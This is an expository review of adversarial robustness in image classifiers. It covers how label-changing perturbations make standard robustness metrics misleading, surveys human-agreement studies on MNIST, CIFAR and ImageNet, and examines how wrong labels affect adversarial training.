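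Even a perfect classifier can fail the constant-label requirement. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where an input is a string of bits and its class depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true class, so a classifier that computes parity correctly has an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0 but a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, the worst possible value. Similarly, a classifier that agreed with people on every hand-edited digit would score at most 12% against the inherited labels, about the same as the certified model's score against human labels.

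*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) states that the constant-label risk can be zero only when the classes lie at least 2ε apart. If two images of different classes are closer than that, some image lies within ε of both, and any answer the classifier gives for that image is wrong for one of them. At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST digit into the same plain grey square, so no classifier could tell the digits apart. At ε = 0.4, images of different classes must differ by at least 0.8 in at least one pixel. MNIST digits almost certainly do, because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A classifier could therefore have a high certified accuracy at this ε even though many images between the original digits show a different class.

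Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions, according to what one compares f(x′) with. They show how far apart these can be with simple rules on strings of random bits. Suppose that the true class is "yes" when two particular bits are both 1, and that a learned rule answers "yes" only when those two and 18 others are all 1. The average number of bits that an attacker must flip depends heavily on the definition:

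| f(x′) compared with | Name | Average flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| the classifier's answer for x | prediction change | about 10 |
| the true class of x | corrupted instance | about 8 |
| the true class of x′ | error region | about 1 |

The learned rule looks very stable because an attacker has to set many bits to 1 before the rule outputs "yes". But setting just the two important bits to 1 makes "yes" the true class, while the rule still outputs "no". This is an invariance-based adversarial example, and only the error-region definition counts it as a failure.

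Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition and treat the other two as possible approximations when the true class of x′ is unknown. The approximation is exact if the classifier is right about x and if nearby inputs always have the same true class, a condition they call "truth proximity". Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer the true-label definition, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) reports that researchers have studied it much less. This is probably largely because a tester can evaluate the constant-label risk using only the labels already in the test set, whereas the true-label risk requires the correct class of every input in the ball.

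The true-label requirement is also harder to learn. Gourdeau and colleagues consider two possible rules, one in which the class equals the first bit of the input and one in which it equals the second. If the two bits are always equal in the training data, a learner can't tell which rule is right, however many examples it sees. An attacker who flips one of the two bits makes the rules disagree, and any learned classifier then has a risk of at least one half under one of them. Digits may contain similar coincidences. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts an 8 in MNIST fairly well, though people presumably don't recognise an 8 that way.

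### Leaving out the images that changed class

Some definitions avoid the conflict by ignoring label-changed images. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, still gives the original class. Balcan and colleagues call the corresponding measure the "constrained adversary" loss. They show that any classifier meeting either the constant-label or the true-label requirement also meets this one, so the measure can't distinguish between the two kinds of classifier. If a tester dropped the 37 label-changed images from the automated edits, the certified model would be right on at least 60 of the other 63, and the score would no longer include its errors on images that had become different digits.

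Another approach is to choose a bound small enough to exclude changes of class. Tramèr and colleagues define ε\*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x another class of the task. Below this size, the constant and true labels agree unless the image becomes impossible to label. However, a classifier that is robust within this bound may still be fooled by larger changes that don't affect the class. The right bound also differs from image to image, so *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a robustness requirement that adapts to the distances between classes in the data.

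Muthukumar and colleagues let the limit depend on direction as well. Their measure, projected displacement, is how far an edit moves an image in the "unsafe" directions described earlier, relative to the distance at which the class would change. It allows large amounts of blur or noise but is high for an edit that moves the image straight towards another class.

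## Do models that score as more robust agree more with people?

On images of digits altered enough to change their correct label, classifiers built to resist attacks agree with people less often than an undefended network does. The results for photographs are more mixed. Adversarial training makes some of a network's responses more like people's, but among networks trained this way, those with higher robust accuracy have not reliably agreed with people more.

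### Defended and undefended digit classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues compared an undefended network with five defended classifiers. All six classify 99% of unmodified digits correctly. The comparison covers only images whose correct label changed when they were modified, so a classifier must choose the new digit to agree with people.

Two of the defended classifiers were adversarially trained with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the norm bound. One network was trained against ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3 and the other against ℓ2 changes up to 2. A third classifier, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model fits the image best. Binary-ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white, then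 does the same. The fifth, ℓ0 Sparse, is designed to withstand changes to a small number of pixels.

The table shows how often each classifier agreed with people, followed by its robust accuracy with inherited labels under attacks meant to make it fail.

| Classifier | Agreement, ℓ0 edits | Agreement, ε = 0.3 | Agreement, ε = 0.4 | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 attack | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
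| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* | 45% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% | 63% | 60% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 56%* | 0% | 16%* | 0% | 7% |
| ℓ2 PGD | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* | 40% | 0% |

The asterisks mark edits outside the bound a defence was designed for. For example, the ℓ∞ PGD network was trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but an ℓ0 edit can turn a black pixel white. Tramèr and colleagues say these entries should not count as attacks on the defence. Without those entries, the defended classifiers agree with people on 38–58% of the ℓ0 edits and 8–18% of the edits at ε = 0.4, still well below the undefended network's 80% and 51%.

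Binary-ABS has by far the highest robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 and the lowest agreement with people. Its rounding step probably explains much of this, because it returns most pixels to their original values, as in the simple rounding classifier described earlier. This protects the classifier from meaningless noise but also erases most of the new digit.

The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with about 55 ℓ0 edits, 21 edits at ε = 0.3 and 37 at ε = 0.4, so at ε = 0.4 Binary-ABS's 8% is three images and the undefended network's 51% is 19. At ε = 0.3, the undefended network beat ℓ0 Sparse by only three images, which could easily be chance. However, the undefended network comes first in all three columns.

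The order among the defended classifiers is less consistent, so robust accuracy alone doesn't predict how often a classifier agrees with people. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the three they consider most robust to ℓ0 changes (ℓ0 Sparse, Binary-ABS and ℓ2 PGD) have the lowest agreement on ℓ0 edits. But ABS has about the same ℓ0 robust accuracy as ℓ2 PGD and agrees with people more than twice as often. The ℓ∞ PGD network has no robustness to the ℓ0 attack, yet its agreement with people is 24 points lower than the undefended network's.

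The comparison also favours classifiers that change their answers easily, because keeping the old answer is always wrong on these images. It leaves out edited digits that kept their class, and the undefended network might do worse on those. The undefended network fails completely under attacks aimed at it, so these results don't justify leaving a network undefended.

### Training against larger changes

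The six classifiers differ in design as well as in robustness, so Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks of one design with PGD, varying only the training bound from ε = 0 to ε = 0.4. Networks trained with larger bounds agreed with people less often on the label-changed digits. The result was similar when they trained with a bound on the summed size of all pixel changes (ℓ1) and tested on the ℓ0 edits. These results support Jacobsen and colleagues' claim from a year earlier that training for norm-bounded robustness makes classifiers more vulnerable to invariance-based examples.

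Robust training reduces agreement with people even at perturbation bounds where it gives little or no protection. A network trained at ε = 0.2 has a robust accuracy of 6% against PGD at 0.3 and 0% at 0.4, yet it agrees with people less often than the undefended network on label-changed digits at both bounds. Tramèr and colleagues found some loss of agreement even in networks trained with bounds below 0.1, so choosing a small bound doesn't fully avoid the problem.

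### Why a classifier can be too robust

It may seem odd that a network can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still get 99% of ordinary test digits right. Tramèr and colleagues' explanation is that a tidy dataset contains features that predict the label and survive large perturbations but do not define the class. They call these features "overly robust" and show how they work in an artificial task with two classes, + and −. Two numbers in each input matter most:

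- x₁ is +½ for class + and −½ for class −. It defines the class, because the oracle returns the sign of x₁.
- x₂ is either +1 or −1, and its sign matches the class with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.

k depends on where the inputs come from. Among all possible inputs, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the class. People who assemble a dataset remove unusual inputs, which Tramèr and colleagues represent by lowering k to just above 1. At k = 1.1, x₂ matches the class about 95% of the time.

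Suppose a classifier learns to use only x₂ and is right on about 95% of the dataset. An attacker has to move x₂ by at least 1 to change its prediction, which is impossible under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.99, so its robust accuracy is also about 95%. But moving x₁ by a little more than ½ is enough to change the true class. For example, subtracting 0.6 from x₁ turns the input (0.5, 1) into (−0.1, 1), whose true class is −, while the classifier still predicts +. The attacker can do the same to every input the classifier gets right, so the classifier's worst-case agreement with the oracle is 0%.

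A classifier that looks only at x₁ always agrees with the oracle. With inherited labels, however, its robust accuracy at this bound is 0%, because the attacker can always reverse the sign of x₁ and the classifier correctly changes its answer. Adversarial training at this bound would therefore favour the classifier that uses the wrong feature. (The full model also has a small share of wrong labels in the dataset, which hardly affects these figures.)

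The same task includes many other numbers, which account for ordinary adversarial examples. Each is mostly noise, with an average slightly above zero for class + and slightly below for class −. With 10,000 of them, the averages are only +0.01 and −0.01, but together the numbers help predict the class. An attacker can reverse their combined effect by shifting each one by 0.02. A classifier that relies on these numbers is too sensitive, while one that relies on x₂ is too insensitive.

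The clue to an 8 from the previous section, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, may work like x₂ in MNIST, because a change of 0.4 can't move a nearly black or nearly white pixel past 0.5. The certified defence described earlier is further evidence that such features exist, because it performs well on unseen test digits despite ignoring changes of class. But the experiments don't show which features the trained networks use.

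If developers know that a feature is irrelevant to the class, they can vary it at random in the training data so that it no longer predicts the label. In the artificial task, randomising x₂ would leave x₁ as the only strong clue. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the training digits slightly before adding the adversarial noise. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on label-changed digits at ε = 0.4. High robust accuracy became harder to achieve as ε grew, as they had expected, because at large ε a high score requires answers that people consider wrong. Networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less than the undefended network did.

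### Letting two classifiers disagree

A different set of test images can reverse the ranking. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until two classifiers confidently gave different answers, such as 7 and 3. At least one classifier must be wrong, so this method needs no automatic label. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST images.

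Of the nine digit classifiers, ABS best predicted people's ratings of the images made from noise, but it agreed with people on only 18% of Tramèr and colleagues' label-changed digits at ε = 0.4. A network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 bound also predicted the ratings better than ordinary networks did, but the ℓ2 PGD network had the lowest agreement on the ℓ0 edits. The two tests penalise different mistakes. Many of the images made from noise look meaningless to people, so a classifier scores worse on them if it detects digits that aren't there, while on the edited digits it scores worse if it keeps the old label.

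Golan and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with seven classifiers and 60 people. A hybrid model that learns what images look like as well as how to label them predicted people's ratings best. The two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the ordinary networks. But no classifier in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

The most direct test on larger photographs is *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026), which used four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. The classifiers' robust accuracy under AutoAttack at that bound ranges from 42% to 62%. To avoid images that look like noise, the researchers searched among those that a GAN can generate. A search program adjusted the GAN's input, including the mix of two classes,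 until one classifier confidently predicted one class and a second confidently predicted the other.

The experiment used eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, race car and garbage truck. It had three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 images in total. Sixty participants each chose between the two classes for 168 images, so every image received ten judgements. The images have no source image to inherit a label from, and each mixes two target classes, so a single target label wouldn't make sense either.

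On images made to split it from another classifier, each of the four matched people's choices about half the time:

| Classifier | Match with people's choices |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

The majority choice of the other nine participants predicted a person's answer 85.0–86.8% of the time, so people largely agreed about what they saw.

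However, the average of 50% follows from the design. The two classifiers in each pair always choose different options out of two, so every human answer matches exactly one of them. If one scores 60%, the other must score 40%. The same is true of the images on which all ten participants agreed, where the four classifiers matched people 45.3–54.5% of the time.

The four scores could have differed much more under this design. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who followed one classifier's preferences but disagreed with each other a realistic amount. That classifier then scored 85.5–87.9%, which would leave an average of about 38% for the other three. In the real experiment no classifier stood out, and people's choices didn't differ significantly from an even split for any of the six pairs of classifiers. So none of the four has category boundaries close to people's while the other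 three are wrong.

### Robust classifiers that had no part in making the images

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. These classifiers weren't used to make or choose the images, so the design didn't fix their average agreement with participants at 50%. They agreed with individual participants on 60.7–73.2% of judgements, with an average of 67.3%. Two participants who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. This 14-point difference (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0) is the study's best evidence that robust classifiers differ from people more than people differ from each other.

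The four original classifiers scored similarly, 64.6–72.0%, on images designed to make other pairs of classifiers disagree. Much of the disagreement with people is therefore specific to the classifier the search targets. A tester who uses only images made against other classifiers may miss this disagreement.

Among the 17 outside classifiers, more robust ones did not agree with people noticeably more often. Reznik and colleagues correlated robust accuracy, ordinary accuracy and network size with two measures of agreement. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. With only 17 classifiers, a moderate correlation could easily be missed, so these results are weak evidence that no relationship exists.

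The study includes no undefended classifiers for comparison, so it doesn't show that adversarial training reduces agreement on photographs. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within small bounds around real photographs, and the study's images lie outside those bounds. The researchers also selected images on which good classifiers disagreed, and participants could not answer "neither", so 67.3% is not a typical rate of agreement.

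### Evidence that robust training helps

Several other experiments suggest that adversarial training does make networks more like people. According to *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small perturbations found with robust networks, but not with ordinary ones, can strongly change which object people see. This is compatible with the digit results, because perturbations that change a robust network's answer may often change people's answers too, even if the network misses many of the changes that people notice.

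*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested the second possibility more directly. The researchers recorded a network's internal activity at one stage as it processed a photograph, and adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. The two images are then equivalent to the network from that stage onwards, so if people recognised the same object in both, they would be ignoring the same differences as the network. Participants chose which of 16 categories each image belonged to. For ordinary networks, images matched at the last stages were nearly always unrecognisable. Images from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Training with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes didn't have this effect.

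How recognisable the images were to people depended much more on whether a network had adversarial training than on how robust it was. Across 26 visual networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and could have been chance (P = 0.099). Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes the images more recognisable.

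The benefit may also depend on which differences a network ignores. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) searched for images that were as different as possible from a reference image at one stage of a network while still producing a similar response for the object's class. Maximising the difference in the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, while maximising it at a late stage changed things like viewpoint or the number of objects. In all cases, the 25 participants recognised images from a robust network more often than images from an ordinary one, but the advantage shrank at later stages.

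Feather and colleagues start from noise and search for any image the network treats like the photograph, which can expose a network that accepts nonsense. Tramèr and colleagues instead start from a real digit and make a small change intended to give it a new class. Adversarial training could plausibly make a network less likely to accept nonsense but more likely to miss a real change of class, because it trains the network to keep the same answer for every image near a training example.

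### When people can no longer name the image

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) suggests that even robust networks assign far too many images to a class. The paper estimates the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. The dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an ordinary network's set for one class has about 3,060 dimensions, so almost any kind of change is possible within it. For the most robust networks, the average is about 250, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

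In the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested, these sets had smaller dimensions when the network was more robust. Most images sampled from the sets look like noise, but a few from the most robust networks show a recognisable horse, dog or deer. This fits Feather and colleagues' finding that adversarial training narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The gap may be somewhat smaller than the figures suggest, though, because the photographs in CIFAR-10 don't include every image that people would call a horse. The researchers also judged the samples themselves rather than collecting human labels.

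Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, did ask people, in a pilot with five participants. The attack reverses the usual norm bound by requiring the image to move at least a given ℓ2 distance from the original while the network keeps its correct answer. Borji compared these images with ones that had random noise of the same size. The network, an ordinary one trained on CIFAR-10, kept the correct answer for all of the attacked images:

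| Minimum ℓ2 distance | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct, attacked images | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People correct, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

At a distance of 16, people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time, so most of these images had become impossible to label rather than changed to a different label. The network scores 100% on them with inherited labels, but a tester who asked people would remove most of them from the test. There were only 12 judgements of attacked images at the largest distance, but the fall from 88% to 8% is too large to be chance. People did about as badly with random noise, so the attacked images are unusual because the network still gets them right.

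Borji ran the same attack on an adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 45%, and it succeeded every time, as it did on the undefended network. Success here means only that the network kept its answer after a large enough change to the image. The participants saw images made with the undefended network, so the pilot doesn't show whether people would also fail to recognise images made with the robust one. Feather and colleagues' results suggest that people might recognise those more easily.

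## What happens when a model is trained on the wrong labels?

Wrong labels distort the scores of finished networks, but developers also train networks on modified images, and a network then learns wrong answers from wrong labels. Rauter and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST by retraining networks on the same edited digits with two sets of labels, one from an algorithm and one from people.

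### Retraining on 500 edited digits

The experiment started with two small networks of the same design. The first learned only from ordinary digits. The second also went through adversarial training with PGD at ε = 0.3. Each round used 1,000 freshly attacked digits, because the attack depends on the network's current state.

Rauter and colleagues retrained each network twice on their 500 edited digits from Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm, once with the algorithm's labels and once with human labels. Each human label was the most frequent answer of ten people.

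The tests used all 10,000 ordinary MNIST test digits, 100 digits perturbed with PGD at ε = 0.3, and 100 digits edited by hand for Tramèr and colleagues' study. On the hand-edited digits, an answer counted as correct if it matched the human label. The last row of the table shows a later experiment that used edited and perturbed digits together for training.

| Starting network | Retraining | Ordinary digits | Perturbed digits | Hand-edited digits |
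|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Standard | edited digits, algorithm's labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Standard | edited digits, human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarially trained | none | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarially trained | edited digits, algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarially trained | edited digits, human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
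| Standard | edited digits with human labels, plus perturbed digits | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The standard network could no longer recognize ordinary digits after training on the algorithm's labels, but lost only 5 points of accuracy after training on human labels for the same 500 images. The algorithm's labels harmed the adversarially trained network less, but its accuracy was still lower than with human labels, by 7 points on ordinary digits, 35 on perturbed digits and 39 on hand-edited ones.

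Accuracy on ordinary images can therefore be a poor warning of bad labels. A developer who saw only the 92.0% might not notice the problem. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports a similar pattern for networks trained on MNIST with some labels assigned at random. As the share of wrong labels grew, the error under attack rose sharply, while the ordinary test error rose much more slowly. *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation* (2024) describes adversarially training MNIST networks with up to 30% wrong labels and concludes that finding and removing the mislabelled examples is essential.

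### What human labels did not repair

Human labels prevented the collapse but did not make the standard network more robust. It still failed on every perturbed digit, and its score on hand-edited digits fell slightly. The adversarially trained network gained 9 points on hand-edited digits but lost 37 on perturbed ones, probably because the retraining included no perturbed digits.

Rauter and colleagues therefore added the 500 edited digits, with human labels, to every round of adversarial training. The resulting network classified 79.0% of the perturbed digits and 71.0% of the hand-edited ones correctly. They didn't try this with the algorithm's labels, so it isn't known how much the human labels contributed. None of the retrained networks matched the 80.0% that the standard network scored on hand-edited digits before any retraining.

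These results come from single runs of one small network on one dataset. With 100 test images, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the fall from 80.0% to 77.9% is too small to distinguish from sampling error. The fall to 7.9% on 10,000 digits is far too large to be sampling error. The paper also reports scores of 57.9% and 52.1% without explaining them, although a test on exactly 100 images can only give whole percentages.

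The results also fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the network trained on both kinds of digits had reached 87% on perturbed digits and 76% on hand-edited ones, better than at the end of training. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping early, but a developer would need a separate set of images to decide when, because using the test scores to choose would overstate the network's performance.

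Many of the hand-edited images probably still show the original digit. Tramèr and colleagues made 50 hand edits at ε = 0.4, and 88% of them changed class. If the other 50 were their edits at ε = 0.3, where 26% changed class, about 57 of the 100 images show a new digit. A network that always gave the original digit would then score about 43%, well above the two networks retrained on the algorithm's labels.

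### Combining the two robustness scores

To compare networks that are good at different things, Rauter and colleagues calculate a weighted average. If ψ is the share of edited digits among all the attacked digits a network will face, then

combined robustness = ψ · (accuracy on edited digits) + (1 − ψ) · (accuracy on perturbed digits).

The network trained on both kinds of digits has the highest combined score when ψ is between 0.430 and 0.898. In the table, it is 13.1 points better than the adversarially trained network on edited digits and 9.9 points worse on perturbed ones, so their combined scores are equal when 13.1ψ = 9.9(1 − ψ), which gives ψ = 0.430. It is 9 points worse than the standard network on edited digits and 79 points better on perturbed ones, so their combined scores are equal at ψ = 0.898.

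| Share of edited digits (ψ) | Standard | Adversarially trained | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.0% | 82.7% | 77.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| 0.8 | 64.0% | 64.1% | 72.6% |

The advantage is under 2 points for an even mix and largest near ψ = 0.8. The limits are far too uncertain to report to three decimal places. If the network trained on both had classified three fewer perturbed digits correctly, the lower limit would have been 0.50. The score also assumes that an attacker modifies every image, so accuracy on ordinary digits doesn't affect it.

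### Did the algorithm get the labels wrong?

Rauter and colleagues conclude that the algorithm "does not correctly determine the labels". They don't report how many of the 500 labels differed from people's answers, and the paper doesn't link to code or data that readers could use to count them.

It is also unclear which label they used, because they call it the label of the "starting input". The algorithm, as Jacobsen and colleagues describe it, begins with a source image, so the phrase most naturally means the label inherited from that image. But it could also mean a target label, taken from the training image that the algorithm moves the source towards. People would then disagree with the label when an edit failed, not when it succeeded.

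The fall to 7.9% gives some support to the target label. A network that always answered "5", the rarest digit in the MNIST test set, would score 8.9%. The retrained network did worse, so it had probably learned to confuse digits systematically, which suggests that most of its training labels were wrong. But people in the earlier study still saw the original digit in 74% of the automated edits at ε = 0.3. If Rauter and colleagues' edits were similar, most inherited labels would have been right and most target labels wrong. However, they don't say which norm or bound they used, and for ℓ0 edits both kinds of label were wrong about half the time or more.

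The adversarially trained network's results are more consistent with inherited labels than with target labels. After retraining on the same labels, it still classified 92.0% of ordinary digits correctly. Such networks tend to keep their original prediction when someone edits a digit, so inherited labels would mostly match its existing predictions, while target labels would contradict them. Its score on hand-edited digits also fell by half, as expected if retraining had made it ignore edits.

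Inherited labels could also explain the standard network's collapse if Rauter and colleagues kept only the edits that changed the digit, because all 500 inherited labels would then have been wrong. The published results don't settle the question, but comparing the 500 labels with the classes of their source images would.

### Copied labels in ordinary adversarial training

The digit-editing algorithm is designed to change an image's class. An ordinary attack is designed only to increase the network's error, and developers give the attacked image the label of the original. Dong and colleagues argue that this practice also produces wrong labels, which cause *robust overfitting*. In this common problem, accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

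Dong and colleagues treat the true label as a set of probabilities, so an attack can make a copied label partly wrong, as in the earlier example of the 3s. They prove a lower limit on the share of wrong labels in a training set of attacked images. Apart from a term that shrinks as the set grows, it is

share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M.

q is the average true probability of the assigned label, so it is close to 1 if the photographs are clear. L limits how fast the true probabilities change as the image changes, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that change. For small ε, the formula's limit rises with the size of the attack and the ambiguity of the photographs. For large ε, the second term dominates and the formula no longer guarantees any wrong labels. This version assumes the attacker knows the true probabilities, and the version for real networks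 has additional error terms.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. Robust overfitting was weaker with smaller attacks and with photographs that networks found easy to classify. They also attacked a set of training photographs once and trained an ordinary network on the results. The network overfitted with attacks of size 16/255 but not with random noise as large as 80/255, so a large distortion isn't enough to cause overfitting. But random noise and attacks differ in more than their effect on the label. For example, an attack adds patterns that networks can use to predict a class, even if people don't notice them.

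Dong and colleagues then replaced the copied labels. They adversarially trained one network and used its predicted probabilities to label attacked images for a second network. On CIFAR-10, each new label was 80% softened prediction and 20% copied label. They chose this mix automatically, using separate validation images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, both at the best point in training and at the end.

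| Dataset | Copied labels, best | Copied labels, end | New labels, best | New labels, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

The new labels almost eliminated the decline, which shows that they are better for training. The experiment doesn't show that they are closer to what people see, because no one looked at the attacked images.

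The conflict should be greater with larger attacks. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows a CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255, although standard adversarial training still labels it "frog". Doubling the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced the accuracy of PGD training on ordinary photographs from 81.12% to 64.93%. TRADES, another widely used method, even became less robust at 16/255, with its accuracy under one attack falling from 27.82% to 18.87%. Larger attacks are also harder to learn from for other reasons, so wrong labels may not explain all of these losses.

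Addepalli and colleagues' solution treats two kinds of attacked image differently. For the first kind, it penalises the attack for changing the image's appearance and trains the network to keep its original answer. For the second, which may look like a new class, the network learns a mixture of its predictions for the original image and for a strongly attacked version. Addepalli and colleagues consider human labels too expensive to collect during training, so they again use the network's own prediction instead.

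### Wrong labels or hard images?

Softer labels could also help for a reason unrelated to changes of class. Some photographs are so hard to classify under attack that a network can only memorise them, and a less confident label pushes it less strongly to do so. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that robust test accuracy began to fall just as the network started to fit the hardest training photographs. Removing hard photographs partway through training improved the results, more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. They also propose keeping these photographs but softening each one's label in proportion to how hard the photograph is.

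Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, tested the memorisation explanation by making labels wrong on purpose. They trained 60 networks of the same design and found 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs that all 60 misclassified under attack. They then shuffled the labels of those photographs and trained a new network. It still learned nearly all of the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the original labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of easy photographs did severe damage.

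So for the hardest photographs, a correct label was no more useful to this network than a random one. This is hard to explain if the overfitting comes mainly from labels that the attack has made wrong. The number of hard photographs also depended on the network, from 8,979 for a small design to 1,559 for a large one, although the original photographs and labels were the same. But each network produces its own attacks, so the attacked versions differed, and changes of class could still account for some of the hard cases.

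Lee and Chung also trained "student" networks on labels predicted by four robust "teacher" networks. The most robust teacher, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, produced a student with a robust accuracy of 44.39%, while the least robust, with 56.94%, produced one with 55.47%. This suggests that predicted labels do not help because they are close to the truth, since the best teacher would then have produced the best student. The least robust teacher's predictions were much less confident on the hard photographs.

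Human labels for attacked training photographs could help separate the two explanations. If wrong labels cause the overfitting, training on labels based on what people see should reduce it more than training on labels softened by the same amount at random. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Lee and Chung collected such labels.

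## Do small perturbations of photographs also change the label?

Some small perturbations do change the correct label, even within the bound that most CIFAR-10 tests use. Bartoldson and colleagues had people label the attacked photographs that fooled their best classifier, and concluded that 727 of the 10,000 test photographs no longer showed their original class. This seems to happen mainly when an attack targets a robust network, because ordinary networks fail after changes that people hardly notice.

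### Why a small bound seemed safe

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers typically choose the permitted changes so that every modified image keeps its true label. Their public ranking uses bounds from earlier studies, including ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

The distances between real images seem to support this choice. According to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), images of different classes in four collections, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST, are 3 to 7 times as far apart as a typical attack can move them. So no permitted change can turn a photograph of a horse into one of the collection's photographs of a dog. But an attacker only needs an image that people would call a dog, and the nearest such image may be much closer than any dog photograph in the collection, as the hand-edited digits showed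 for MNIST.

### Changes of the same size can look very different

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested the assumption on 399 people. Each person classified 25 images from one of three groups: unmodified images, images changed to fool only a network, and images changed to fool both the network and people. The changes in the last two groups were about the same size.

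A member of the team made the misleading digit images by hand. For the photographs, the researchers used an automated attack guided by structural similarity, a score of how alike two images look. They aimed for high similarity in one group of photographs and low similarity in the other. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

| Images and size of change | Unmodified | Attacked to fool the network | Changed to mislead people too |
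|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

So the size of a change doesn't determine whether people still see the same class. People were still confident about the misleading digits, averaging 4.19 on a five-point scale, but averaged only about 3 for the misleading photographs. Many of those photographs had probably become hard to name rather than clearly showing a different object. The results count agreement with the original label, so they can't separate these two outcomes.

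The changes were also larger than those in standard tests. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1, or about 25/255, is three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and an ℓ2 change of 6 is 12 times the limit in RobustBench's ℓ2 ranking. Sharif and colleagues chose the ℓ2 limit of 6 themselves because they found no published limit for imperceptible changes.

### Why attacks on robust networks change what people see

An attack searches for any permitted change that makes the network misclassify the image. Against an ordinary network, it can usually succeed by combining many faint patterns that people don't notice, like the thousands of weak clues in Tramèr and colleagues' artificial task. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on such patterns. To fool a robust network, an attack has to alter stronger clues, such as edges, textures and colours, many of which people also use.

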